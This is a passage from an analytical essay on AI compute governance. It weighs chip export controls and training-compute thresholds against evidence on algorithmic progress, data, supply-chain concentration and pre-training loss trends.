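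To justify the restriction, a government must believe that *some* serious dangers come from models that only large amounts of compute can produce, such as a model that can do AI research by itself. This is a weaker claim than the one Gupta and Reddie attack. Small targeting models do not refute it, just as the fact that people can kill with rifles is no argument against controlling enriched uranium.

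The counterexamples are a problem for a government that wants chip controls to keep AI weapons in general out of an opponent's hands. One aim of the 2022 controls was to slow China's military modernisation, but they could hold back Chinese frontier models without stopping any targeting systems. The counterexamples are a bigger problem for thresholds, which work only if most of the dangerous models are above the line. *The LLM Mirage* therefore mainly challenges the use of compute to keep weapons scarce and to identify whom to oversee. Gupta and Reddie would still keep thresholds, but revise them whenever tests showed that developers could produce a dangerous ability on cheaper hardware.

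Their political argument may be more damaging to the forecasts. They say that because the US government never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, it had no standard of evidence to meet before reversing course. The Commerce Department issued a worldwide framework for chip exports in January 2025 and announced within four months that it would rescind it. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved sales of H200-class chips to selected Chinese customers. A forecast that assumes a restriction will halve a rival's compute growth for five years will overstate the delay if the restriction lasts only two, even if the forecast's equations are right.

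Brookings' argument for looser controls is weaker. It assumed in February 2026 that scaling had "hit a wall" and that superintelligence was not close, but the acceleration METR measured later that year undercuts that assumption.

### A lever that expires

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute starts from a very different position in *The Closing Window* (2026), since he wants governments to be able to stop frontier development if they judge it too dangerous. The plan he considers would ban training runs above a compute threshold, move all but small clusters of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that would weaken the threshold, and let rival states verify all of it.

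The threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters to train and models trained below the threshold are harmless. Algorithmic progress makes both conditions less likely to hold. Suppose that a catastrophically dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train today and that an unmonitored cluster can perform 10²⁴. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. At the slow end of that range, the unmonitored cluster could train the dangerous model in a little over six years, and at the fast end in about 20 months. If the trend continued until a single consumer graphics card could train it, Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible.

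Compute controls can also fail suddenly. If someone trains a dangerous model and its weights leak, limits on training come too late, because a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. States have no way to prove to one another that they have deleted every copy. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the option of restraint and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model. Political obstacles, such as states refusing inspections, are often easier to undo.

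Governments would lose nothing by dropping compute restrictions that had never delayed anyone. But if restrictions work now and are becoming less effective, governments have a reason to impose them early, tighten them as algorithms improve, and use the delay to put lasting protections in place. Barnett therefore recommends cheap preparations, such as tracking chips and offering small customers cloud access instead of selling them hardware.

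Critics often cite small models that match the previous year's much larger ones as evidence both that compute gives only temporary leverage and that compute doesn't matter. The evidence fits the first conclusion better, because during the intervening year only developers who could afford the larger model had the capability.

Compute controls lose their leverage sooner for some aims than for others. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) replies to the efficiency argument that developers with more compute will very likely stay ahead, so governing the moving frontier should be enough. That is a fair answer if the aim is to keep a rival behind or to find the leading developers, but not if the aim is to keep a particular capability scarce, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen doesn't become safer when a better model exists elsewhere.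 Barnett's argument is therefore strongest against controls meant to keep a capability scarce or to delay a dangerous one for many years. It also applies to oversight once dangerous training runs fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

### Why the share of progress from algorithms does not settle the matter

Critics often base their case on where recent progress has come from. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and design, and concludes that export controls alone will largely fail to slow China. That conclusion doesn't follow from this fact alone, because a large share of progress from algorithms reduces the leverage of controls only if that progress would continue without the restricted compute.

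In the earlier example, the developer's compute grows fourfold a year, or twofold under a restriction, while its algorithms improve threefold. If the algorithms improved tenfold a year instead, they would account for much more of the developer's progress. The table shows how long a thousandfold gain in effective compute would take at each pace.

| Algorithmic progress before the restriction | No restriction | Restricted, algorithms unaffected | Restricted, algorithms slow in proportion |
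|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 2.8 years | 3.9 years | 5.6 years |
| 10x a year | 1.9 years | 2.3 years | 3.7 years |

If algorithms improve regardless of compute, their larger share cuts the delay from about 13 months to five, as the critics expect. But if algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, the restriction doubles the waiting time with either share.

This also narrows the fourth premise. Cotra's 2020 model lets algorithms improve at their own pace whatever happens to compute, so critics can't object that it ties the two together. That objection applies to Whitfill and colleagues, who assume that algorithmic progress depends entirely on experiment compute, and it succeeds only if the actual dependence is weaker.

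DeepSeek, the critics' favourite example, shows how hard this is to judge from outside. The widely quoted $5.6 million cost of its V3 model covered only the final pre-training run. It left out the hundreds of earlier experiments that produced the efficient methods, as Gregory Allen told a committee of the US Congress, and those experiments also needed chips.

Critics do have some evidence that part of the progress would continue under compute controls. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues separate improvements that help at every scale from those that pay off mainly in large training runs. Developers could keep finding and using the first kind with few chips, so they conclude that hardware limits may slow progress but cannot stop all of it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) goes further and suggests that only very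 tight caps would slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

But Epoch AI thinks that much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a few changes that work best at large scale, and that better data might account for most software progress. Developers without enough chips to reach that scale would gain less from those changes. If most progress comes from better data, the critics' case is stronger, provided that developers can collect and clean the data without running large models.

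## The case that compute is still the strongest and most visible lever

Defenders of compute controls can accept that algorithms improve quickly, that talented people matter, and that small new models overtake large old ones. They argue that compute still drives progress at the frontier, so a developer that loses chips slows down. They also argue that governments can see and withhold chips far more easily than people, ideas or data. On this view, even if compute were only one of four equally important inputs, it would still be the one a government could control.

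Sastry and colleagues support the claim about progress by pointing to developers' spending. The compute used to train notable AI systems grew 350-million-fold in 13 years, doubling about every six months, while the computation a dollar buys doubled only about every two years. Developers spent more to make up the difference, which they would hardly have done if their models had not kept improving.

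According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to use a data centre owned by its competitor xAI, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another. That is more than Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. But Anthropic's annualised revenue had recently more than tripled in a quarter and it needed chips to serve its customers, so the price reflects what chips are worth to the business and doesn't show how much they speed up research.

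Compute can make a developer easy to find even when growth in compute explains little of its progress. METR's team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration in 2026, so a forecast based on training compute alone would have missed it. But a regulator could easily have found Anthropic, which at the end of 2025 was using roughly 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, much of it on one Amazon campus in Indiana.

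A regulator deciding whose models to test needs only a rough correlation between heavy compute use and dangerous capability. A government that wants to delay frontier models or hold back a rival needs both claims to be true, because it gains nothing by withholding an input that developers can do without.

### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI. Outsiders can find it (detectability), its owner can keep others from using it (excludability), regulators can measure it (quantifiability), and few companies make it (supply chain concentration). They rate each input and the resulting trained model on all four properties.

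| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, but the reasons behind them are mostly sound. Compute is detectable, for example, partly because AI clusters are so large. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, drawing more than 25 megawatts, was notably large in 2024. By the end of 2025, OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, about 75 times as much. Epoch AI can estimate from outside which companies own most of the world's leading AI chips. Nobody could compile such a list for algorithms, because people can develop them with very little equipment. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic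 Innovation in Frontier AI Models* estimates that eight H100s would have been enough for half of the innovations it catalogues.

But finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. Google owned around a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI can only guess that Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used slightly under half of that. Unless auditors can check for themselves, outsiders depend on disclosures such as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which describes how the company divides its compute.

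Compute is excludable because anyone who wants to use a chip must own it or rent it from someone who does, and the owner can cut off a customer. One developer's use of a chip also prevents another from using it at the same time, so xAI can't train on the chips it is renting to Anthropic.

Governments have less control over ideas than over compute. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Developers can keep their algorithms secret, and they increasingly do. OpenAI described GPT-2's design in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. This secrecy slows rivals but gives governments little control, because developers choose what to hide. Governments can influence where talented people work by granting or refusing visas, though civil liberties rightly limit how far they can go.

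The claim that compute is quantifiable needs more qualification. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, whereas there is no comparable unit for researchers, since measures such as citation counts vary by field and favour older scientists. But outsiders have much more trouble telling how many operations went into a particular model. According to Kaplan, public estimates of the training compute of Claude models have typically been too high. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 43,000 H100s for three months if they worked at 30% of their peak speed. That is only 2.5% of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, so even someone who knew exactly how many chips it had could be wrong about its largest training run by a factor of ten. A regulator therefore needs the developer's own records to enforce a training threshold.

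### The supply chain in 2026

The market shares that Sastry and colleagues cited date from 2020 to 2023, and chip manufacturing has since become more concentrated. In their figures, the Taiwanese company TSMC and its Korean competitor Samsung together held 74.3% of the market for making other companies' chips. TSMC alone held 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

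Chip design, by contrast, has become less concentrated. Nvidia used to have more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips, but many large buyers now design their own AI chips. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its in-house TPUs. Controls on Nvidia alone would therefore miss much of the world's compute, but controls on manufacturing would also cover Google's chips, because TSMC makes chips for both companies.

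Supply is also slow to expand. Chen (2026), in *AI hands foundries pricing power*, expects a prolonged shortage of high-bandwidth memory and of advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors. A developer that one supplier turns away will find little spare capacity elsewhere.

The narrowest point in the chip supply chain is lithography, in which a machine uses light to print a circuit pattern on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes commercial extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which are needed to make the most advanced chips. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. ASML also has 98.7% of the market for the older immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Chipmakers can use those to reach the 7-nanometre generation, which TSMC began producing in 2018. TSMC now makes 2-nanometre chips. No EUV machine has entered China since 2019,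 which is one reason American developers have more compute than Chinese developers.

To estimate how long this will last, Low, Turner and Dean (2026) use ASML's history as a baseline in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. They suggest a starting estimate of the mid-2030s for large-scale commercial use of Chinese immersion DUV machines and the late 2030s for EUV, to be adjusted for China's advantages and handicaps. A working machine is only an early step. ASML shipped its first EUV tools in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV for commercial production until 2019.

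A month after that forecast, China began producing its own immersion DUV machines for delivery to major chipmakers in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). This makes an earlier date for DUV more likely, although the machines have not yet been proven in large-scale production. They would let China make more older-generation chips but would not close the gap in quality. China has also announced progress on EUV, but Jo (2026) doubts that it is close to catching up in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

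### Two effects of better algorithms

The critics' best evidence is that training a model of a given quality keeps getting cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that such gains have two simultaneous effects. The *access effect* lets more developers reach a given capability. The *performance effect* lets every developer build a better model on the same budget, so those with the most compute still reach new capabilities first.

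Suppose a leader trains its models with 10²⁶ FLOP and a follower with 10²⁵. Better algorithms triple both developers' effective compute each year, and neither buys more chips. A capability that requires 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's algorithms is within the leader's reach after one year and the follower's after 3.1 years. By then the leader's effective compute is 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, still ten times the follower's. If Whitfill and colleagues' estimate is right, that tenfold lead makes the leader's time horizon, the length of tasks its models can complete, about 2.8 times the follower's.

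The follower's lag depends on the ratio between the two compute budgets and on how fast effective compute grows:

lag in years = log(compute ratio) / log(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

| Both developers' compute | Algorithmic progress | Lag with a tenfold difference in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3x a year | 25 months |
| Constant | 10x a year | 12 months |
| Grows 4x a year | 3x a year | 11 months |

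Faster progress shortens the lag without changing the tenfold ratio, so critics and defenders can both be right when they say that others soon catch up and that the leader stays ahead. Keeping a capability scarce depends on the lag, which is shrinking.

The example assumes that both developers benefit equally from better algorithms. The leader may benefit more, because it employs more researchers and keeps their discoveries to itself. Many improvements also work better in larger training runs, which would widen the gap between the two developers. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gain in pre-training efficiency over the past decade to improvements of this kind.

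Followers can also narrow the gap with the leader by downloading a released model or stealing an unreleased one. They catch up on some tasks because performance has a ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute adds almost nothing there.

The developer with the most compute doesn't always lead. Google has more compute than any other company, but in May 2026 Epoch AI thought Google DeepMind looked behind OpenAI and Anthropic in agentic coding, where a model programs by itself. Anthropic had about 70% as much data-centre capacity as OpenAI, yet was competing with it. Talent and choice of research can easily decide the order when developers have similar amounts of compute. The prediction by Pilz, Heim and Brown is much safer when one developer has ten times as much compute as another.

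### Whether efficiency increases spending on compute

After DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models, Epoch AI argued that algorithmic progress would probably increase spending on compute, even as a share of the whole economy. This would be a rebound effect, like the one that occurs when people with more efficient cars drive further. Many commentators instead expected demand for advanced chips to fall, since developers could now achieve more with less compute.

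Whether more efficient algorithms increase spending on chips depends on demand. Suppose a new algorithm halves the compute needed for any result. Spending on chips falls by 30% if developers and their customers then want 1.4 times as much effective compute, but rises by 40% if they want 2.8 times as much. Spending rises when the price elasticity of demand is above 1, meaning a 1% fall in price raises the quantity people want by more than 1%.

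Spending on AI compute has risen. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025, and its president testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. Demand did not collapse, contrary to some commentators' expectations. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, yet the price of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30% in 2026.

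This is weaker evidence that efficiency *caused* the increase. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by a fairly steady 70% a year, so better algorithms may have arrived during a boom already under way. The rebound is also limited, because those companies' investments already take up most of their operating profits. If the leading developers come to use most of the world's compute, continued fourfold growth would require investment to more than double every year.

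The extra compute has not necessarily gone into larger training runs, either. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. If training compute had grown at least fourfold a year since then, a frontier model in 2026 would have taken more than 60 times as much. Judging by Kaplan's figure of under 10²⁶ FLOP, most of the Claude models released that year took less than five times as much as GPT-4. Anthropic was buying far more compute, so much of the increase must have gone into other work, such as experiments and serving customers. The rebound is therefore a good reason to expect chips to remain worth controlling, but not to expect the most capable models to stay above a fixed training threshold.

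Every developer benefits from greater efficiency, which also weakens the critics' argument that controls push restricted developers to innovate. Sastry and colleagues observe that the incentive to improve algorithms is already very strong without controls, because a better algorithm lets a developer do more with the same compute. Scarcity may still strengthen that incentive, but developers with plenty of chips are looking for the same improvements.

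### Following the frontier

Defenders of compute controls argue that as training costs fall, regulators can focus on the newest frontier capabilities and stop trying to control older ones. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* accepts that small amounts of unregistered compute would escape control, on the grounds that the most powerful models are likely to pose the greatest risks to international security.

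That is enough if the danger comes from being ahead, but not if it begins at a fixed level of capability. Suppose a model that can help an amateur make a pathogen takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and algorithms improve threefold a year. A regulator oversees everyone who trains with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If that threshold stays fixed, a developer could train the dangerous model below it after 3.1 years. If the regulator raises the threshold fourfold a year to keep overseeing only the leaders, a developer could do so after 1.4 years, about 20 months sooner. Hooker's proposal to scrutinise only the highest-ranking models each year could have the same weakness if the ranking followed the frontier.

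To keep the pathogen model under oversight, the regulator would have to lower the threshold instead, to about 10²⁴ FLOP after five years. Such a run needs around 500 H100s for three months. Many companies and universities could assemble that cluster, and it would be much harder to spot than the leading developers' gigawatt sites. The threshold would then cover far more developers, and compute would be losing its main advantage over the other inputs, which is that it is easy to detect.

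Kaplan's disclosure has made some observers think this point is near. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worries about plans that would make algorithmic progress public on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every cluster large enough to exploit it. A reply on the same page points out that Kaplan was describing most of the year's Claude models, so the largest may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of that size would also draw around 55 megawatts before cooling, which is difficult to hide. The worry is more justified for models that used considerably less compute.

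Pilz, Heim and Brown value watching the largest compute users because those developers will probably discover a dangerous capability first, which gives everyone else time to prepare, though they do not claim this solves the problem permanently. In the two-developer example that time is between 11 and 25 months, provided nobody releases or steals the leader's model. How useful that time is depends on whether defenders can use a better model to their advantage. In cybersecurity they often can, by finding and fixing vulnerabilities before attackers with weaker models exploit them. In biology, a better model may not lead to a cure for an agent that a weaker one helped to design, so governments would need to use the time to secure other things an attacker needs, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

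## How much recent progress came from compute

How long a follower trails the leader and how much delay a restriction causes both depend on how fast algorithms improve. Published estimates range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year. They differ mainly because they measure different things, but also because outsiders rarely know how much compute a model took to train.

### Dividing the credit

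Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so forecasters use logarithms to divide its growth between the two. If training compute grows 4.5-fold in a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. Compute's share of that growth is log 4.5 divided by log 13.5, or 58%. If algorithms improve sixfold instead, compute's share falls to 46%.

Nobody directly observes how much algorithmic improvements have added to AI capability. Capability and training compute have both grown roughly exponentially for years, so researchers cannot use the trends alone to separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms. They need models that depart from the trend, such as a recent model trained with unusually little compute.

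Suppose a 2024 model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP scores 100 on a capability index. A 2025 model trained with the same compute scores 106, and a second 2025 model with the same algorithms as the first but four times the compute scores 110. A year of algorithmic progress therefore added six points, and quadrupling compute added four. Gaining six points from compute alone would take an eightfold increase (4 to the power of 1.5), so that year's algorithmic progress had the same effect as using eight times the compute.

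The calculation requires the training compute of all three models, which leading developers rarely publish. Researchers can use open-weight families such as Llama to measure how much extra compute raises scores, but they have to guess how much compute a closed model used. If a developer's new model scores ten points higher than its model from a year earlier, effective compute has grown 32-fold. An outsider who thinks the developer used four times as much training compute will attribute an eightfold gain to algorithms. If the developer only doubled its compute, the true gain was sixteenfold. Outsiders have typically overestimated the training compute of Claude models, so calculations like this one have probably underestimated Anthropic's algorithmic progress.

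### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold

In the best-known estimate, Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a little under a threefold reduction each year. The estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the post-training methods behind much of the progress since then.

A newer estimate starts from test scores, which reflect both stages of training. No single benchmark works for long, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore joined 38 benchmarks into one scale. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, much as chess ratings apply to both players and puzzles, and assumed that

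score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, and a benchmark's slope determines how quickly its scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers chose the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models. The fit used no information about release dates or compute, but the capability of the best models still rose steadily, by about 0.55 units a year, which is roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

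Combining this trend with estimates of training compute, Epoch AI concluded that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. This figure is higher than the older one partly because it includes gains from post-training. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 0.51 units higher than GPT-4o, or about eleven months of progress at the usual pace. But o1 also used more inference-time compute on each question, so a calculation based only on training compute will count the benefit of that extra compute as algorithmic progress.

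Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. His team's estimate, published in 2020, was 1.68-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a sceptical review whose author says they have no experience training language models, suggests that developers' figures include some gains that are also counted as compute. Suppose a developer runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed, then buys more. The larger number is harder to coordinate, so the rate drops to 40%. Its engineers then restore the rate to 60% and record a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. An outsider who multiplies the new number of chips by 60% has already counted that gain as compute.

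The highest estimates measure how quickly developers catch up with a capability that another developer has already reached. For each level on a capability index, the analyst finds the model that reached it with the least training compute to date, then measures how fast that minimum falls. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the minimum fell 16-fold a year at the median across levels, and nearly 60-fold a year on a weighted average.

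Critics suspected that a few inefficiently trained models were responsible for the higher figure. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 used a great deal of compute for their capability, so almost any later model would look like a huge improvement on them. Leaving both out reduces the weighted average to 44-fold but doesn't change the median of 16-fold, so the two models explain only part of the higher figure.

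A more serious problem is that the results vary widely, from a yearly fall of about twofold at one level of capability to 30,000-fold at another. The second figure is extrapolated to a full year from less than seven months of data, which exaggerates any peculiarity of the models involved. Developers may also have tuned later models more closely to benchmarks, and many later models use more inference-time compute. Even so, one critic of the method predicted a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year for models at the level of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Catching up is probably much faster than threefold a year, but nobody has measured it precisely.

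| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | About 3-fold | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Amodei, 2025 | About 4-fold | A developer's guess, possibly including better use of chips |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | About 6-fold | Capability of the best finished models |
| Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | Least compute used to match an existing capability |

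Forecasting when the leading developer will reach a new capability requires a rate for the frontier, such as the sixfold one. The catch-up rate is better for estimating how long a capability will stay scarce. At threefold a year, the compute a capability requires falls a hundredfold in a little over four years. At 16-fold a year, that takes 20 months.

The catch-up rate also depends on the leaders. Followers can train on a stronger model's outputs, and they know from its existence that its capabilities are possible. If a cap held the leaders back, followers would gradually run out of better models to learn from. Adding the catch-up rate to a forecast of frontier progress would therefore make a restriction on the leaders look much weaker than it is.

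### Improvements that pay off at scale

These estimates all treat algorithmic progress as separate from compute. But some algorithmic improvements help more in larger training runs, so a developer can get more out of an old idea by buying more chips.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. Suppose this design makes training 1.1 times as efficient as an older design at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer that adopts it for small runs will see little benefit at first. If the developer then scales up to 10²⁵ FLOP without changing anything else, a comparison with the older design will show a fourfold algorithmic gain, most of which appeared because compute grew.

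Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT FutureTech examined how much past algorithmic progress works this way in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They found two changes whose benefit grew strongly with scale. The first was the move from LSTMs, older networks that read text one step at a time, to the Transformer. The second was Chinchilla scaling, DeepMind's 2022 correction to the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from.

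Other well-known changes contributed much less. Mixture-of-experts designs roughly doubled efficiency. Five further refinements, including new ways of encoding word positions and better ways of splitting text into pieces, together improved it by a factor of less than 1.5. Gundlach and colleagues could account for Epoch AI's historical estimate mainly through the two scale-dependent changes.

This helps explain how the measured gain could keep growing for years after the Transformer appeared. Suppose the Transformer's lead over the LSTM was ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018. Measured against the LSTM, algorithms would seem to have improved by about 39% a year, even if nobody had invented anything in between. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that changes to the learning algorithm itself, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction,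 have contributed only about a tenfold gain since 2018, or some 30% a year. This is the author's rough guess, and it excludes better data, longer inputs and new kinds of post-training.

If much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress depends on growing compute, restricting compute has a larger effect than simply dividing past progress between compute and algorithms suggests. A developer that stops scaling up loses both the extra compute and the larger gains its existing methods would have produced with it. A rival limited to small training runs gets less from the leader's published ideas than the leader does. This strengthens the case for using compute controls to delay frontier progress or hold back a rival. It adds less to the case for using them to keep a capability scarce, because improvements that help at small scale still reduce the compute needed to reproduce old capabilities.

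Davidson replies that the effect's size depends on how a company measures its progress. The MIT result covers a decade in which compute grew enormously, but companies probably compare their latest algorithms with those of a few months or a year earlier, when training runs were only somewhat smaller. Suppose a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵, and that matching the second model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP. The usual calculation then gives a gain of about 3.3-fold.

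To remove the effect of scale, the company can run its 2026 algorithms with only 10²⁵ FLOP. In Davidson's example, the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, so the gain is 2.5-fold, still most of the original figure. Davidson mainly asks whether AI systems could set off a software-only singularity, and concludes that scale dependence makes this only slightly less likely.

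Even modest scale dependence can add a good deal to a long delay. In this example, effective compute grows tenfold a year, so a thousandfold gain takes three years. If a cap freezes the size of training runs but researchers keep finding improvements at the same pace, the gain takes 5.7 years at the 3.3-fold figure and 7.5 years at the 2.5-fold figure. A forecaster who ignored scale dependence would underestimate the delay by almost two years.

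These numbers are illustrative, and Davidson is guessing at how companies make their estimates. He asks the companies to publish results at both scales. A company could get these results by retraining small versions of its models, which would show how much algorithmic progress could continue during a freeze.

### Better data

Most estimates also count improvements in data as algorithmic progress, because they let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Developers remove poor text, change the order in which a model sees its training data, use existing models to produce new text and pay experts to write examples. They spend billions of dollars a year on expert data alone, which suggests that it improves their models.

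A small language model called nanochat gives some idea of the size of the effect. It matches OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, while training nanochat costs $73, so the cost fell roughly 600-fold in seven years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests how the gain might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
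|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| More efficient use of the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

Without the cheaper hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or slightly less than twofold a year, and better data is the largest part of it. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas nanochat is trained on carefully selected educational text. However, only the total was measured, and the breakdown is a guess that fits it. The tasks also favour a model trained on educational text.

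Whether data can replace compute depends on how a developer gets the data. Text by human experts is expensive but takes little compute to obtain, so a developer that is short of chips can buy more of it. Once someone publishes a good dataset, other developers can copy it for almost nothing. In both cases, better data weakens a restriction on compute.

Text that a model writes is different, because producing it takes compute. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and generating a token takes about two. Suppose a developer trains a small model on text generated by a model ten times as large. For each of the small model's parameters, training takes about six operations per token and generating the text takes about twenty. Generating the text therefore uses more than three-quarters of the total compute, and a figure for the small model's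 training run alone would exclude that share.

Much of post-training also takes compute. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. The developer can write better tasks, but the model still has to attempt them many times.

A developer with restricted access to compute can often substitute data written by people or generated by another developer's model. Data it must generate itself is less of a substitute, because generating it uses compute. When the developer trains on a stronger model's outputs, someone else has already done most of the computation. Data is therefore more useful for catching up than for extending the frontier, where there is no stronger model to learn from.

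### What the loss curves show

Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that separate pre-training from other sources of progress. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate pre-training loss using the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 50%, the loss for that word is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, and a higher probability would give a lower loss. The model's loss, also called its log-perplexity, is the average over every token in a test text.

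OpenAI measured its models' loss on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). This means the typical probability that the model assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

Most of this improvement is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The speed-up could be from fourfold to tenfold.

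Kaplan responded with Anthropic's curve and compared both companies' losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. That version is a rescaled form of the measure Ho and colleagues developed.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
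| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

OpenAI and Anthropic used different test texts and units, so their models' losses are not comparable. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. The changes across each company's own models are more informative.

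The capability score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had a larger pre-training run and a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o, but scored only 10 points higher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, infers that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. A forecast based on pre-training compute alone would have missed most of that progress.

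Compute may still have contributed a lot in those years, since reinforcement learning uses compute, and so do the long chains of reasoning that these models produce when they answer. The loss curves show that better pre-training was not the main cause of progress, but they can't show whether the gains from post-training came from better methods or from more compute.

The rapid fall in loss in 2026 is just as hard to split between compute and other causes. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training FLOP rather than release dates, which would answer much of the question. Without that plot, the fall could reflect larger runs, better methods or better data. Pachocki describes it as a wave of fundamental advances in pre-training, which suggests that new methods were important. He thinks a similar wave could follow as soon as 2027.

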